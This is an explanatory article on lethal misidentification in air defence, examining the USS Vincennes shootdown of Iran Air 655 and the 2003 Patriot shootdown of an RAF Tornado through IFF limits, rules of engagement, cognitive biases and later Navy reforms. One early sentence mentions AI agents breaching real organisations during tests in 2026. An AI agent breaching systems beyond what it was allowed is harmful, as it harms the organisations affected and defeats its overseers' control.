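# Lethal misidentification: USS Vincennes, the Patriot fratricides, the 2021 Kabul drone strike and what they imply for AI agents

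## How a radar track or a person comes to be labelled a threat

Lethal misidentification is the killing of people whom soldiers, or the automated systems they run, have wrongly classified as a threat. When the dead belong to the same or an allied force, soldiers call it fratricide or friendly fire. Otherwise the dead are mostly civilians, the largest group of protected persons (people whom a force may not attack). The missile usually hits the object the crew meant to hit, but that object is not what they took it to be, so the cause lies in the judgements made before launch.

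Inquiries have documented some of these errors in detail. The cases include the Iranian airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, the two aircraft that US Patriot missile batteries destroyed in 2003, the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021, and an incident in which soldiers discounted a white flag. Later shootdowns include Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a US Navy jet hit by USS Gettysburg, and F-15s over Kuwait. In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task by taking actions themselves, breached real organisations during tests, raising a related question about software.

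### From the first echo to the launch

When an aircraft leaves an airfield and flies towards a warship or a missile battery, the defenders go through a sequence that the U.S. Army (2020) manual on air and missile defence divides into six steps: surveil; detect; track and identify; evaluate the threat and assign a weapon; engage; and assess. Other services use different terms for much the same actions.

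Machines do the surveillance and detection. When a radar picks up an echo, the computer opens a track, which is a record of the detected object's position, speed and altitude, with a number and a label. From then on the crew work from the track, which appears as a symbol on a screen, and its label largely determines what they believe the object is.

Labelling involves two questions that people easily confuse. Classification, in the Army's usage, means working out an object's type, model or nationality. Identification means working out whether it is friendly or hostile. A mistake about type can be enough to get an object labelled hostile. If a crew classifies a contact as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the radar's crew, nobody needs to ask separately whether it is friendly.

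Who does the labelling depends on the system. On ships with Aegis, the US Navy's combination of radar, computers and missiles, people do it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, stressed in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was "still a matter for human judgment". In a Patriot battery, a US Army unit with a ground radar and missile launchers, software does more. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), it recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, and the crew see the resulting symbol. People influence that label too, some of them long beforehand, when they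 choose the criteria.

The next step is threat evaluation, which means working out what the contact is heading for, and where and when it will strike. A computer can calculate this for a ballistic missile, but for an aircraft someone has to guess the pilot's purpose from course, speed and height.

The Army's six steps include no warning, because a missile has no pilot to warn. Commanders add one when a contact may have a pilot. US ships in the Persian Gulf in 1988 had orders to try other warnings if a radio call went unanswered. These included locking on with fire-control radar, firing flares, flashing searchlights, training the guns and firing warning shots. Some of these would do little to warn an airliner's crew. Civil aircraft normally carry no equipment that detects a radar lock, and the investigators noted that Navy ships expected no reaction to one.

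A commander called the engagement authority decides whether to approve a shot. The Army calls the linked series of these commanders the kill chain, and wants the lowest possible level to hold this power. A crew who believe they are under attack may fire in self-defence on their own judgement, which shortens the chain further. The Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide.

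Assessment follows the launch and, in the Army's definition, covers how effective the engagement was and whether to fire again. No step after the launch requires anyone to recheck the label.

A person on the ground is labelled through a similar sequence. A drone's camera or a soldier's eyes replace the radar, and a description that analysts pass along ("the man with the bag") replaces the track. People supply nearly every label, at least until software begins to propose targets. There is also no equivalent for people on the ground of the automatic query that aircraft can answer.

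### Identification friend or foe

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. An interrogator on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft sends the query as a group of pulses, and their spacing determines which kind of code the transponder sends back. The interrogator's operators or equipment then compare the reply with the codes they hold.

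The kinds of query are called modes, and the Ministry of Defence counts five, which can work in parallel or alone:

- Mode 1 returns a short unencrypted code, which the crew can set in the cockpit. All Coalition aircraft over Iraq used it in 2003.
- Mode 2 returns a four-digit military code for the unit or aircraft.
- Mode 3 is the one that military and civil aircraft share. An air traffic controller assigns a four-digit code and the pilot dials it in. Each digit runs from 0 to 7, which gives 4,096 codes.
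- Mode 4 is encrypted, so a valid reply requires the right key.
- Mode 5 is its encrypted successor.

The harder an IFF reply is to fake, the stronger the evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A valid Mode 4 reply is strong evidence, but a Mode 3 reply is weak because almost any aircraft can send one. The tones in *FM 44-46*, a US Army manual for teams who fire missiles from the shoulder, reflect this difference. A Mode 3 reply produces one long beep, which means "possible friend". A wrong reply or no reply produces a string of short beeps, which means "unknown". If the operator hears nothing, the interrogator is faulty or not connected. None of the tones means "foe", because IFF can only confirm friends and any other aircraft remains unidentified.

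An aircraft's failure to answer an IFF query is weak evidence that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed without the pilot knowing. A battery that lacks the current codes for a mode cannot use that mode to recognise friendly aircraft, even if they are answering. An airliner cannot reply to a Mode 4 query. In the Tornado shootdown, the aircraft's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, and the battery had not loaded its Mode 1 codes.

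Transponder replies can also mislead. U.S. Department of Defense investigators recorded that Iranian military aircraft had used Modes 1, 2 and 3 and at times followed commercial air routes. On 18 April 1988, during fighting in the Gulf, Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened US units sent no codes all day. An attacker could therefore look like an airliner or send no signal at all. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs concluded that for a commander under threat a military code was "only one piece in the puzzle".

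### Rules of engagement and the default label

Rules of engagement are a force's orders on when it may fire. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for American military lawyers, describes them as based on national policy goals and mission requirements as well as law. Few soldiers see the full text, and infantry usually get a short version on a pocket card.

US rules permit forces to fire on a target because of its status or its conduct. Status is enough if a competent authority has declared a force hostile and the soldier has identified the target as part of it. Under the policy in *Marine Corps Embassy Security Guards and other special security*, US forces then "need not observe a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent" before they engage. Forces may also fire on a target that has attacked or shown that it is about to, whatever its identity. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's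 *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), an edition since replaced, treats self-defence against such conduct as both a right and an obligation of unit commanders. Forces should still try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, and their response should be proportional.

*Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2021) criticises the conduct route, blaming imprecise definitions in the 2005 standing US rules of engagement, among other directives, for widespread confusion of self-defence with ordinary attack. Hostile intent is also harder to identify than a hostile act, because a soldier has to infer it rather than see it.

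What an operator infers about an object depends partly on its default classification, the label a system or crew gives it before they know anything about it. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, ships were instructed to start every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", including airliners. The same ships' rules of engagement looked strict by comparison. They required positive identification before anyone declared an aircraft hostile and fired on it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent.

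When an aircraft already labelled an enemy keeps closing on a ship and ignores warnings, it appears to show hostile intent, and the exception then removes the need to identify it. An airliner on its normal route behaves in the same way if its crew do not realise that the warnings are for them. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs defended the captain of the Vincennes on these grounds in his endorsement, writing that the captain could suspect the contact "until proved otherwise" and that "the proof never came". The chairman also thought that without the mistaken report of a fighter, the contact would have kept its default label and the captain would have had to treat it in the same way.

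That defence of the captain has some force, but it is also a severe criticism of the rules, because they put the burden of proof on people who may not have known they had anything to prove. A default of "unknown" requires a crew to find evidence of hostility before they fire, whereas under "assumed enemy" they must find evidence of innocence, and an airliner gives off little of that in a few minutes. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, which oversaw the Gulf force, had by then ordered a correction to the instruction about "all" tracks from Iran.

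### Four mechanisms

Explanations of these errors draw on four mechanisms, and each has a harmless everyday form.

- Expectation bias is reading ambiguous data as the thing one was told to expect. A man whose sister said she would come in a red car waves at the first red car to turn into the street.
- Automation bias is accepting a machine's output in place of one's own check, by acting on a wrong alert or missing what the machine did not flag. A writer lets a misspelt word through because the spelling checker left it unmarked.
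- Scenario fulfilment is unconsciously distorting incoming data until it fits a story already accepted. A traveller who is certain that her train leaves at 9.15 looks at a board that shows 9.51 and reads 9.15.
- Time pressure is having too few seconds or minutes to check a classification before acting on it. A driver at night swerves before he can tell whether the shape on the road is a child or a bag.

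Expectation bias, confirmation bias and scenario fulfilment are different errors, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A radar operator whose briefing warned him of fighters from a certain airfield shows expectation bias if he calls an ambiguous track from there a fighter. Confirmation bias is seeking and weighing evidence so that it favours a conclusion already held. He shows it if he then queries the track for military codes but never opens the airline timetable, or opens it and dismisses a flight that is due. Up to this point he has read every number correctly. He shows scenario fulfilment if he then reports that the aircraft is descending when his display shows it climbing.

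The distinction matters for preventing a repeat. A more neutral briefing might weaken expectation bias, and a checklist that forces a search for contrary evidence might weaken confirmation bias, but neither would correct a misread number, which requires somebody else to look at the display. Scenario fulfilment can also leave an inquiry with a contradiction between what a person reported and what the machine recorded, whereas the other biases may leave only a doubtful reading of poor data.

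The term entered the Vincennes inquiry because the crew's recollections contradicted the ship's data tapes. The investigators asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who thought the concept could apply because under stress "the mind may reject incongruent data".

Unlike the biases, time pressure does not itself push a crew towards any particular label. It removes the check that might have caught an earlier mistake, so the crew keep whatever label they already had. A crew who run out of time are more likely to shoot at a track marked "assumed enemy" than at one marked "unknown", on which they may well hold their fire.

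### The two errors

A crew can err by firing on a harmless aircraft or by sparing an attacker. Suppose they sum up everything they know about a contact in one score for how threatening it looks, and fire whenever the score passes a threshold. In this invented example, harmless aircraft score 0 on average and attackers score 2, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1, the crew fire on 16 per cent of the harmless aircraft and spare 16 per cent of the attackers. With the threshold at 2, they fire on about 2 per cent of the harmless aircraft and spare half the attackers. With the threshold at 0, they fire on half the harmless aircraft and spare about 2 per cent of the attackers.

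Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better evidence can reduce both. If attackers scored 4 on average, a threshold of 2 would keep each error rate to about 2 per cent. A working encrypted transponder, a second radar or a few more minutes all improve the evidence.

The threshold for firing should depend on how bad each error would be. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the contact is an attacker. Let *S* be the loss from sparing an attacker and *H* the loss from firing on someone harmless. Firing has the lower expected loss when *p* × *S* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or when *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *S*). If the losses are equal, the threshold is one half. A commander who counts losing his ship as nine times worse than firing on someone harmless will fire at one in ten, and nine in ten of the contacts that only just reach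 that level are harmless.

The starting value of *p* also matters, and it is lower where civil traffic is dense. The U.S. Department of Defense counted at least 1,775 commercial flights through Oman's air traffic centre in one week of July 1988. If crews had applied a rule that misjudged one harmless flight in a thousand to all of them, they would have labelled nearly two airliners a week as threats.

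Forces can attack something harmless or fail to stop a real threat, and commanders who have just suffered one of these errors tend to guard against repeating it. After Iraqi forces mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules emphasising that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Gaston (2017), who examined how Western forces understand self-defence and hostile intent, reports that many European states read self-defence narrowly. One British soldier described the result as "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Narrow rules can also leave soldiers unable to protect civilians from an attacker.

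The two errors also differ in how soon people discover them. A ship's crew that spares an attacker will find out within minutes. But when a force kills a harmless person on the ground and its officers have already recorded him as an enemy, they may never find out, so the mistake gives them no reason to raise the threshold.

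## Explanations of the Vincennes error and what the US Navy changed

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's crew, who were in a gunfight with Iranian boats, wrongly believed that the aircraft had sent a military code used by Iranian F-14 fighters and, in the last minute, that it was descending towards them. The U.S. Department of Defense investigators had a reasonable explanation for the code. The identification supervisor left his interrogator set to the area around Bandar Abbas airfield while the airliner flew on towards the ship, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

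The crew's reports that the airliner was descending are much harder to explain. The ship's tapes show it climbing continuously from 900 to 13,500 feet, and operators on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, remembered watching it climb.

### Who remembered a descent

At least eight men in the Vincennes's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fight the ship, later recalled the aircraft's altitude as falling or far lower than it really was. Five of their accounts compare with the tapes as follows (distances are in nautical miles).

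| Position | What he recalled | What the tapes hold |
|---|---|---|
| Air tracker, who also read out warnings on the military distress frequency | 12,000 ft at 25 miles, then falling; 7,800 ft at 10 miles | 8,400 ft at 25 miles; 12,950 ft at 10 miles |
| Air intercept controller | 7,700 ft at 15 miles | 11,000 ft |
| Radio talker on the civil distress frequency | 7,800 ft at 450 knots, just before the last warning | about 11,200 ft at 371 knots |
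| Identification supervisor | 7,800 ft at 445 knots and descending, about a minute before launch | 12,000 ft at 380 knots, climbing |
| Tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who managed the air tracks | 10,000 ft at 10 miles and declining | 12,950 ft, climbing |

The controller also remembered seeing 7,800 feet on his console at the moment of impact, so four men reported the same number. But they shared a room and voice circuits. Their reports are correlated evidence, meaning that they seem independent but share a source, so they count for less than four independent reports would. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that three others backed up the tactical information coordinator, but that it was not clear they had reached their view independently.

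The ship taped its external radio circuits, but the investigators' list of recorded circuits does not include the internal one on which the coordinator called out the descent. His words are therefore known only from people's memories, including his own.

### Scenario fulfilment

The Navy psychiatrist and physiologist who proposed scenario fulfilment reached Bahrain, where the investigators were taking testimony, only after the hearings had closed. They thought the coordinator could have misperceived the data in front of him because he was tired, the ship was in combat for the first time, and he had no doubt that an F-14 was flying at it and ignoring repeated warnings.

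The coordinator's conduct fits this explanation. After the identification supervisor announced the fighter's code, the coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only the mode that civil aircraft share. He kept calling it an F-14, including to the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal. He thought the officer in charge of the ship's own air defence was inexperienced and weak, and he took over much of that officer's role. He told the investigators that he used every gap on the circuit to remind the command group of the aircraft during the gunfight, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. General George Crist of US Central Command could find no logical explanation for the reports, because the coordinator's own readout would have shown the opposite.

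The weakness of the diagnosis is that it would fit almost any mistake that made the aircraft look more dangerous. It does not explain why several men settled on 7,800 feet, or on a speed near 450 knots. It also fits the coordinator better than it fits the officer who mattered most, the captain's air-defence adviser, who sat beside the captain with the correct altitude available on his own console. By his own account, the adviser did not misread it. He relied on the men reporting to him: "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Trust in colleagues explains this without a theory of distorted perception.

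### Range read as altitude

The investigators also suggested that the coordinator may have called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes, or that he may have confused the two figures on his readout. The readout was a small text panel that listed a track's course, speed, altitude, bearing and range together.

The investigators mentioned this explanation only briefly, but the numbers fit it well. The coordinator recalled giving a report at every mile after 11 miles. If "eleven, ten, nine" were ranges but listeners heard them as thousands of feet, the aircraft would have seemed to descend 1,000 feet per mile, the same rate as in General Crist's account of the reports. The coordinator also remembered an altitude of 10,000 feet at 10 miles, where the range in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet are the same number.

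This kind of slip can happen without combat stress, although someone expecting an attack would be less likely to catch it. It cannot explain why some operators remembered low or falling altitudes at a range of 15 to 25 miles, before the calls began.

It is also unclear how much the false reports mattered. The chairman placed the first one when the airliner was between 15 and 12 miles away, some 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The coordinator testified that he made the reports at 11 miles, possibly 10, and 9. According to the recorded ranges, the airliner was about 11.5 miles away when Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05 GMT. If the coordinator remembered correctly, his first false report came just after that. However, Rogers listed a reported descent among his reasons for firing, and General Crist thought the adviser's last report of a rapid descent "may have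 been pivotal".

### A second aircraft numbered 4474

When the Vincennes first detected the airliner, the ship's computer gave it track number 4474. Sides had picked up the same aircraft and shared it as number 4131 over Link 11, the radio data link that lets ships pool their tracks. The Vincennes's system correctly merged the two tracks under 4131 and dropped 4474.

About three minutes later the British destroyer HMS Manchester, 150 miles away, joined the link and transmitted a track numbered 4474. This 4474 was a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. The log then shows an operator on the Vincennes selecting 4474 for five seconds. His console would have shown an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

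Rogers built on this in *Storm Center*, his 1992 book with his wife Sharon. He argued that anyone who asked about the contact by its old number would have received another aircraft's data. Dotterway's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), used regression and correlation to compare the recorded figures with the remembered ones, and the results supported him. She argued that the crew failed to tell two aircraft apart because nothing in the system alerted them to the error, and that stress mattered less than the official inquiry had concluded. She and her supervisor, Nancy Roberts, developed the argument further in a 1995 journal article.

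The other aircraft's track would explain two of the strange numbers. The airliner never flew faster than about 385 knots, so the remembered 445 and 450 did not come from its own track, but they are very close to 448. The air tracker's 12,000 feet at 25 miles was some 3,600 feet too high for the airliner, but it matches the other aircraft's altitude at about the time the operator selected it. Someone who heard or saw 11,900 feet and then looked back at the right track would have seen about 9,000, and could have concluded that the contact was descending.

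The official conclusion that no "track crossover" occurred does not rule out that a person confused track numbers 4131 and 4474. The investigators checked whether two aircraft ever carried the number 4131 at the same time, and none did. Two censored copies of the report are public, and readers of the more heavily censored one had little chance of noticing the possible confusion, because the entries on HMS Manchester are blank there and the selection of a distant 4474 appears without explanation.

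The timing is evidence against the theory as an explanation for the last, decisive calls. The second track numbered 4474 left the system forty seconds after the operator selected it, so by about 06:53:45. The investigators found that the altitudes reaching the captain were correct until roughly then. The log also records only one console selecting the number. Dotterway's statistics cannot resolve these problems, because half of her data consists of recollections that may have influenced one another.

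### Memory formed after the event

The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet on the way down, 33 seconds after the first missile hit and about 6 miles from the ship. The investigators concluded that the air controller's figure for its altitude at impact came from that later moment. There was plenty of time for the figure to spread before they began their interviews on 6 July. One man recalled hearing it after the shot, and that evening the ship's formal report gave 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots. According to Time magazine, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told the public soon after the shootdown that the aircraft was descending at 7,500 feet and 520 miles an hour, or about 452 knots.

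The tapes directly contradict one witness, the air tracker. He believed that the contact began to descend between 25 and 20 miles, but the altitudes in his recorded warnings rose from 4,000 feet to 7,000 and then 9,000. He also remembered announcing speeds about 100 knots slower than the other radio talker did, but on the tapes their figures were almost identical.

Such errors can persist even after an investigation has corrected them. In a late-1990s interview with ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomacy, the former defence secretary Frank Carlucci said that the airliner had not been sending a civil code, although the report he approved in 1988 had found that it sent one throughout the flight.

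Memory best explains the agreement on 7,800 feet, but it cannot explain why someone was calling out a descent before the missiles were fired. The most likely explanation is a mixture of causes. The coordinator seems to have mistaken ranges for altitudes in his last calls, and the crew did not check them because they firmly believed the aircraft was an F-14. The second track numbered 4474 may have supplied the speed, and perhaps an earlier impression that the aircraft was descending. Without a tape of the internal circuit, nobody can establish much more.

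### The dispute over the captain

Some critics thought the Navy was examining the wrong period. David Carlson, who commanded USS Sides, wrote in the naval magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that the Vincennes had behaved aggressively for weeks and that others in the Gulf had nicknamed her "Robo Cruiser". He suspected that her crew wanted to show what Aegis could do. The log shows that he judged the contact to be no threat that morning, because of how it would pass his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of fighter radar signals, and precedent. Some of his men thought it was a pilgrim flight. These doubts never reached the Vincennes, and Carlson later explained that he had assumed the cruiser's crew knew something he did not.

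In 1992, "Sea of Lies," a *Newsweek* article by John Barry and Roger Charles, accused the Pentagon of a cover-up and argued that Rogers had gone looking for a fight with the gunboats and followed them into Iranian waters. David Evans, a retired Marine officer and journalist, criticized Rogers's conduct on similar grounds in *Proceedings* the following year. Crowe denied any cover-up before Congress but conceded that the ship had been in Iranian waters. The investigators had recorded in 1988 that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight, but that finding is blanked out in the more heavily censored copy of their report.

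Rogers answered that he was defending his ships. He said he had identified the boats as the ones that had fired on his ship's helicopter earlier that morning, and had been ready to break off until they turned towards him. The rules of engagement barred entry into Iranian waters, but allowed a ship to pursue attackers there if they still posed an imminent threat. His defence therefore depends on whether the boats still posed one. The captain of the frigate USS Montgomery, which was with the Vincennes, thought that two of them were closing in, and his lookouts reported small-arms fire. But when the regional commander asked whether the boats were leaving, he had to rely on the Vincennes for the answer.

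The record favours Rogers on the narrower charge that he was quick to shoot at aircraft. His adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers waited because he had detected no fighter radar. The critics have a stronger case about the hour before. The gunfight took up his attention and led the crew to see the airliner as part of an attack. That explains why nobody had time to check the reported altitude, but not why it was wrong.

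### Klein's reading

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how fire commanders and naval officers make decisions, saw little unusual in the crew's reasoning. In his recognition-primed model, experienced people recognise a situation as a familiar type, which suggests what to do, so they rarely compare options. If the type is unclear, they build a story to explain the evidence and ask how much it leaves unexplained.

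In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein argued that the Vincennes crew settled on the story that best fit their information, but that information was wrong. An attacking fighter would explain the military code, the silence after the warnings and the reported descent, all of which the crew would have had to explain away if the aircraft was an airliner. Klein therefore distrusted explanations that appeal to bias, since the same reliance on expectation would have looked like good judgement if the aircraft had been an F-14. He described another cruiser captain who watched two Iranian F-4s circle closer with their radars on. That captain correctly held his fire because he decided that no pilot who meant to attack would be so conspicuous.

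The crew's experience supports Klein's explanation. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The aircraft they challenged were nearly always military. On the way to the Gulf, the Vincennes crew had practised picking out attackers from ordinary traffic, but they relied mainly on the encrypted identification mode, which could not distinguish an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter.

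Klein's account explains why a captain would believe the reports, but not why the coordinator, whose screen showed an aircraft climbing, would report that it was falling. It also leads to a different remedy. If the reasoning was normal, telling crews to be less biased will achieve little, and the Navy should give them better displays and more practice with harmless traffic.

### What the Navy changed

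The investigators had already asked for some of this. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, and the report recommended adding an option to show it. Crowe wanted the screen to show whether a contact was ascending or descending. Other recommendations were to make the interrogator follow the selected track automatically and to fly practice targets on airline flight profiles in missile exercises. The investigators also called for a study of combat stress.

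In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, which ran through most of the decade. Its researchers ran teams of officers through ambiguous encounters close to shore in a simulated combat information centre. Susan Hutchins reported in *Principles for Intelligent Decision Aiding* (1996) that even experienced teams mixed up track numbers, attributed one aircraft's past behaviour to another, and kept their first assessment after the evidence had changed. These results do not show what happened on the Vincennes, but they make a mix-up between track numbers 4131 and 4474 seem much more plausible.

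The display group then built a prototype decision aid that plotted each contact's height against its range over time, so that operators could see a climb, and set out the evidence for and against a threat. Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins tested it in 1996 with eight expert command teams, who worked either with their usual displays alone or with the prototype added. With the prototype, the teams talked less to clarify the situation, spotted more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These gains are useful, but none of the three measures includes wrongful engagements of harmless aircraft, the error that had prompted the programme.

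The training experiments dealt with how crews share information and test their beliefs. Entin and Serfaty, in *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), trained naval teams to recognise rising stress and to volunteer information before being asked. The trained teams improved on their earlier scores and beat a control group. Marvin Cohen and his colleagues trained officers to question an explanation they had already accepted. An instructor would tell an officer that an infallible crystal ball had ruled out his assessment, and the officer had to find another explanation for the same evidence. Officers who took the training noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternatives.

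The most widely adopted method was a form of debriefing called team dimensional training, which Navy instructors used to train ships' crews. After an exercise, an instructor guides the crew in reviewing their own information exchange, communication, mutual support and leadership, instead of giving them a chronological critique. The decision aid remained a prototype, but its designers used parts of it in later work on shipboard displays.

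## The Patriot battery that shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003

In the first days of the 2003 Iraq war, the computer of a US Patriot battery in Kuwait misidentified an RAF Tornado as an incoming missile, and the soldiers at the screen shot it down. The error began with the computer, whereas on USS Vincennes the computer tracked the airliner correctly and members of the crew misreported it.

The aircraft was Tornado GR4A ZG710, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq. Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main was the pilot and Flight Lieutenant David Williams the navigator. At 02:48 local time on 23 March (23:48 GMT on 22 March), a Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, just after Main had begun his descent, and killed both men instantly. The aircraft was 16 miles from the base, according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006).

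### From a descent to a launch

Most of what the public knows about the engagement comes from the summary of the RAF board of inquiry that the Ministry of Defence published in May 2004. The battery's main job was to protect ground troops, and its crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's computer recognises hostile missiles by stored criteria that include their flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply.

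The Tornado's flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it started down towards Ali Al Salem. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT master's thesis, calls the descent a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the airfield and then dives steeply. Such a dive would look more like a missile than a gentle approach would. However, the thesis relies on published reports, and the ministry mentioned only a descent.

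A symbol then appeared on the crew's screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried the track for IFF, received no reply and fired in self-defence. They fired a single missile, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website.

The IFF query was a weaker check than it looks, because the computer already used a missing reply as one sign of a missile. When the crew queried the track and got no reply, they learned little, since one silent transponder could explain both the missile label and its apparent confirmation. The two pieces of evidence were correlated, like the memories of the four men on the Vincennes who all recalled 7,800 feet.

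### Criteria for every missile in the world

The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. McCarthy points out that Patriot units deploy in many countries and need to detect missiles that fly in different ways. Such broad criteria produce false alarms, which matter far more beside a busy air base than on a test range.

The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. If Iraq does not own a certain type of missile, removing that type from the criteria lets no Iraqi missile through and stops the battery from firing at aircraft that resemble it. With good intelligence about what Iraq had, narrower criteria would have avoided most of the usual trade-off between shooting at friends and sparing attackers. McCarthy argues that even though the data link to the battery was down, the battalion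 headquarters could have passed narrower values over the radio for the crew to type in by hand.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had criticised Patriot's performance since the 1991 Gulf War, found the misclassification hard to understand. In The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) he argued that the only anti-radiation missile in the theatre was the American HARM, which flies at about Mach 2 (some 120,000 feet a minute), while the Tornado was flying at no more than about Mach 0.8 (about 50,000 feet a minute). This is a strong criticism of the classification criteria, since speed alone should have separated the two, but it does not refute the board's account, because criteria written for all the world's missiles may well have included slower ones.

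Postol also had a rival explanation, reported by MIT Technology Review, that neighbouring batteries may have picked up each other's radar signals, producing false targets that the system then matched to real aircraft. Interference seems to have played a part when another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 in early April. The theory isn't needed to explain the Tornado shootdown, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and concluded that its flight profile met the criteria.

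### Why the Tornado did not answer

Ground crew had checked the encrypted Mode 4 before engine start and found it working. The board ruled out external damage to the IFF and the possibility that Williams had switched it off, deliberately or by accident. There was evidence that he checked the switches when he should have. The board thought the most likely explanation was a power supply failure that might not show in the cockpit. There were procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the failure.

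The fault may have begun long before the descent. The board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF query during the mission. If it never answered, other units could have noticed before the Patriot crew did. An RAF Regiment unit with Rapier missiles regularly checked departing aircraft, but it neither reported the Tornado nor logged a fault. McCarthy suggests that the unit may have missed the lack of response, failed to query the aircraft, or had a fault in its own equipment.

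The board thought the battery's lack of Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely. But the power failure would presumably have stopped the transponder from answering in any mode, so the codes could have saved the Tornado only if the fault was instead confined to Mode 4.

Postol doubted whether Mode 4 had failed at all. He read the ministry's summary as meaning that the battery's data recorder had not been running, so nobody could be certain the crew had queried the Tornado properly. The ministry did not draw that conclusion, and reported that the battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working throughout the engagement. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* attributes part of the 12 months the inquiry took to difficulty getting American technical data in a format that British systems could use, so some data evidently existed. But the ministry listed only the aircraft's recorder,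 the wreckage and witness statements as evidence. Postol is right that outsiders cannot check what the crew saw on their screen.

### One minute and no wider picture

The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery, which had its own voice and data links, so they could not see what other radars had identified. McCarthy thinks the voice relay was too slow to have identified the aircraft in the time they had.

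The board considered it likely that a wider picture would have helped the crew recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. The Tornado was keeping to the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, and The Cove reports that the other aircraft of the pair had a working IFF. A crew who knew this would have had good reason to doubt the symbol.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The training focused on generic threats, with little on Iraq's actual missiles or on spotting false alarms.

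The board thought ZG710 would probably have been reclassified if the crew had delayed firing, because its flight path was about to change. A missile homing on a radar keeps coming at the radar, whereas an aircraft that is landing has to level off and line up with a runway. Tracking it for a few more seconds would have given better evidence than a second IFF query, since the track did not depend on the transponder. The ministry did not say how long the delay needed to be, or whether it would have fitted within the minute. The Cove puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes, which is hard to reconcile with an aircraft that had "just begun" to descend.

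Firing early is a reasonable doctrine against a real anti-radiation missile because it leaves time for another shot if the first one misses. The crew could not have known that the label was about to change, and they might have died if they had waited and the missile had been real.

### Eight factors, most of them old

The board named eight contributory factors. The ministry did not date them, so the last column of this table is inferred from the nature of each factor.

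| Factor | What the board found | When it arose |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | Far too broad for the threat from Iraq | When programmers wrote them; nobody narrowed them for the war |
| Patriot rules of engagement | Not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system took for a missile | When commanders issued them, before the engagement |
| Firing doctrine and training | Fast firing, trust in the system, little practice with false alarms | Months or years earlier |
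| Autonomous operation | No wider air picture | When the battery began work without its communications suite |
| Patriot IFF procedures | No Mode 1 codes in the battery | Probably in the preceding days |
| The Tornado's IFF | A fault that the aircrew did not know about | During the mission, though the gap in the cockpit warning was older |
| Routing and airspace control | Approach procedures that took no account of the batteries or their likely arcs of fire | During planning |
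| Orders and instructions | Misleading guidance on flying without IFF | Before the flight |

None of the listed factors is a mistake the crew made in the minute they had to decide. Only the transponder fault arose that night, and even that became dangerous because of an older weakness in the warning system. The decisions about criteria, doctrine and training must have been made at least months earlier.

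The Army had also seen the problem before. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a US military spokesperson as saying that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 evaluation. Patriot also carried out simulated engagements of friendly forces in an April 2002 exercise, less than a year before the war.

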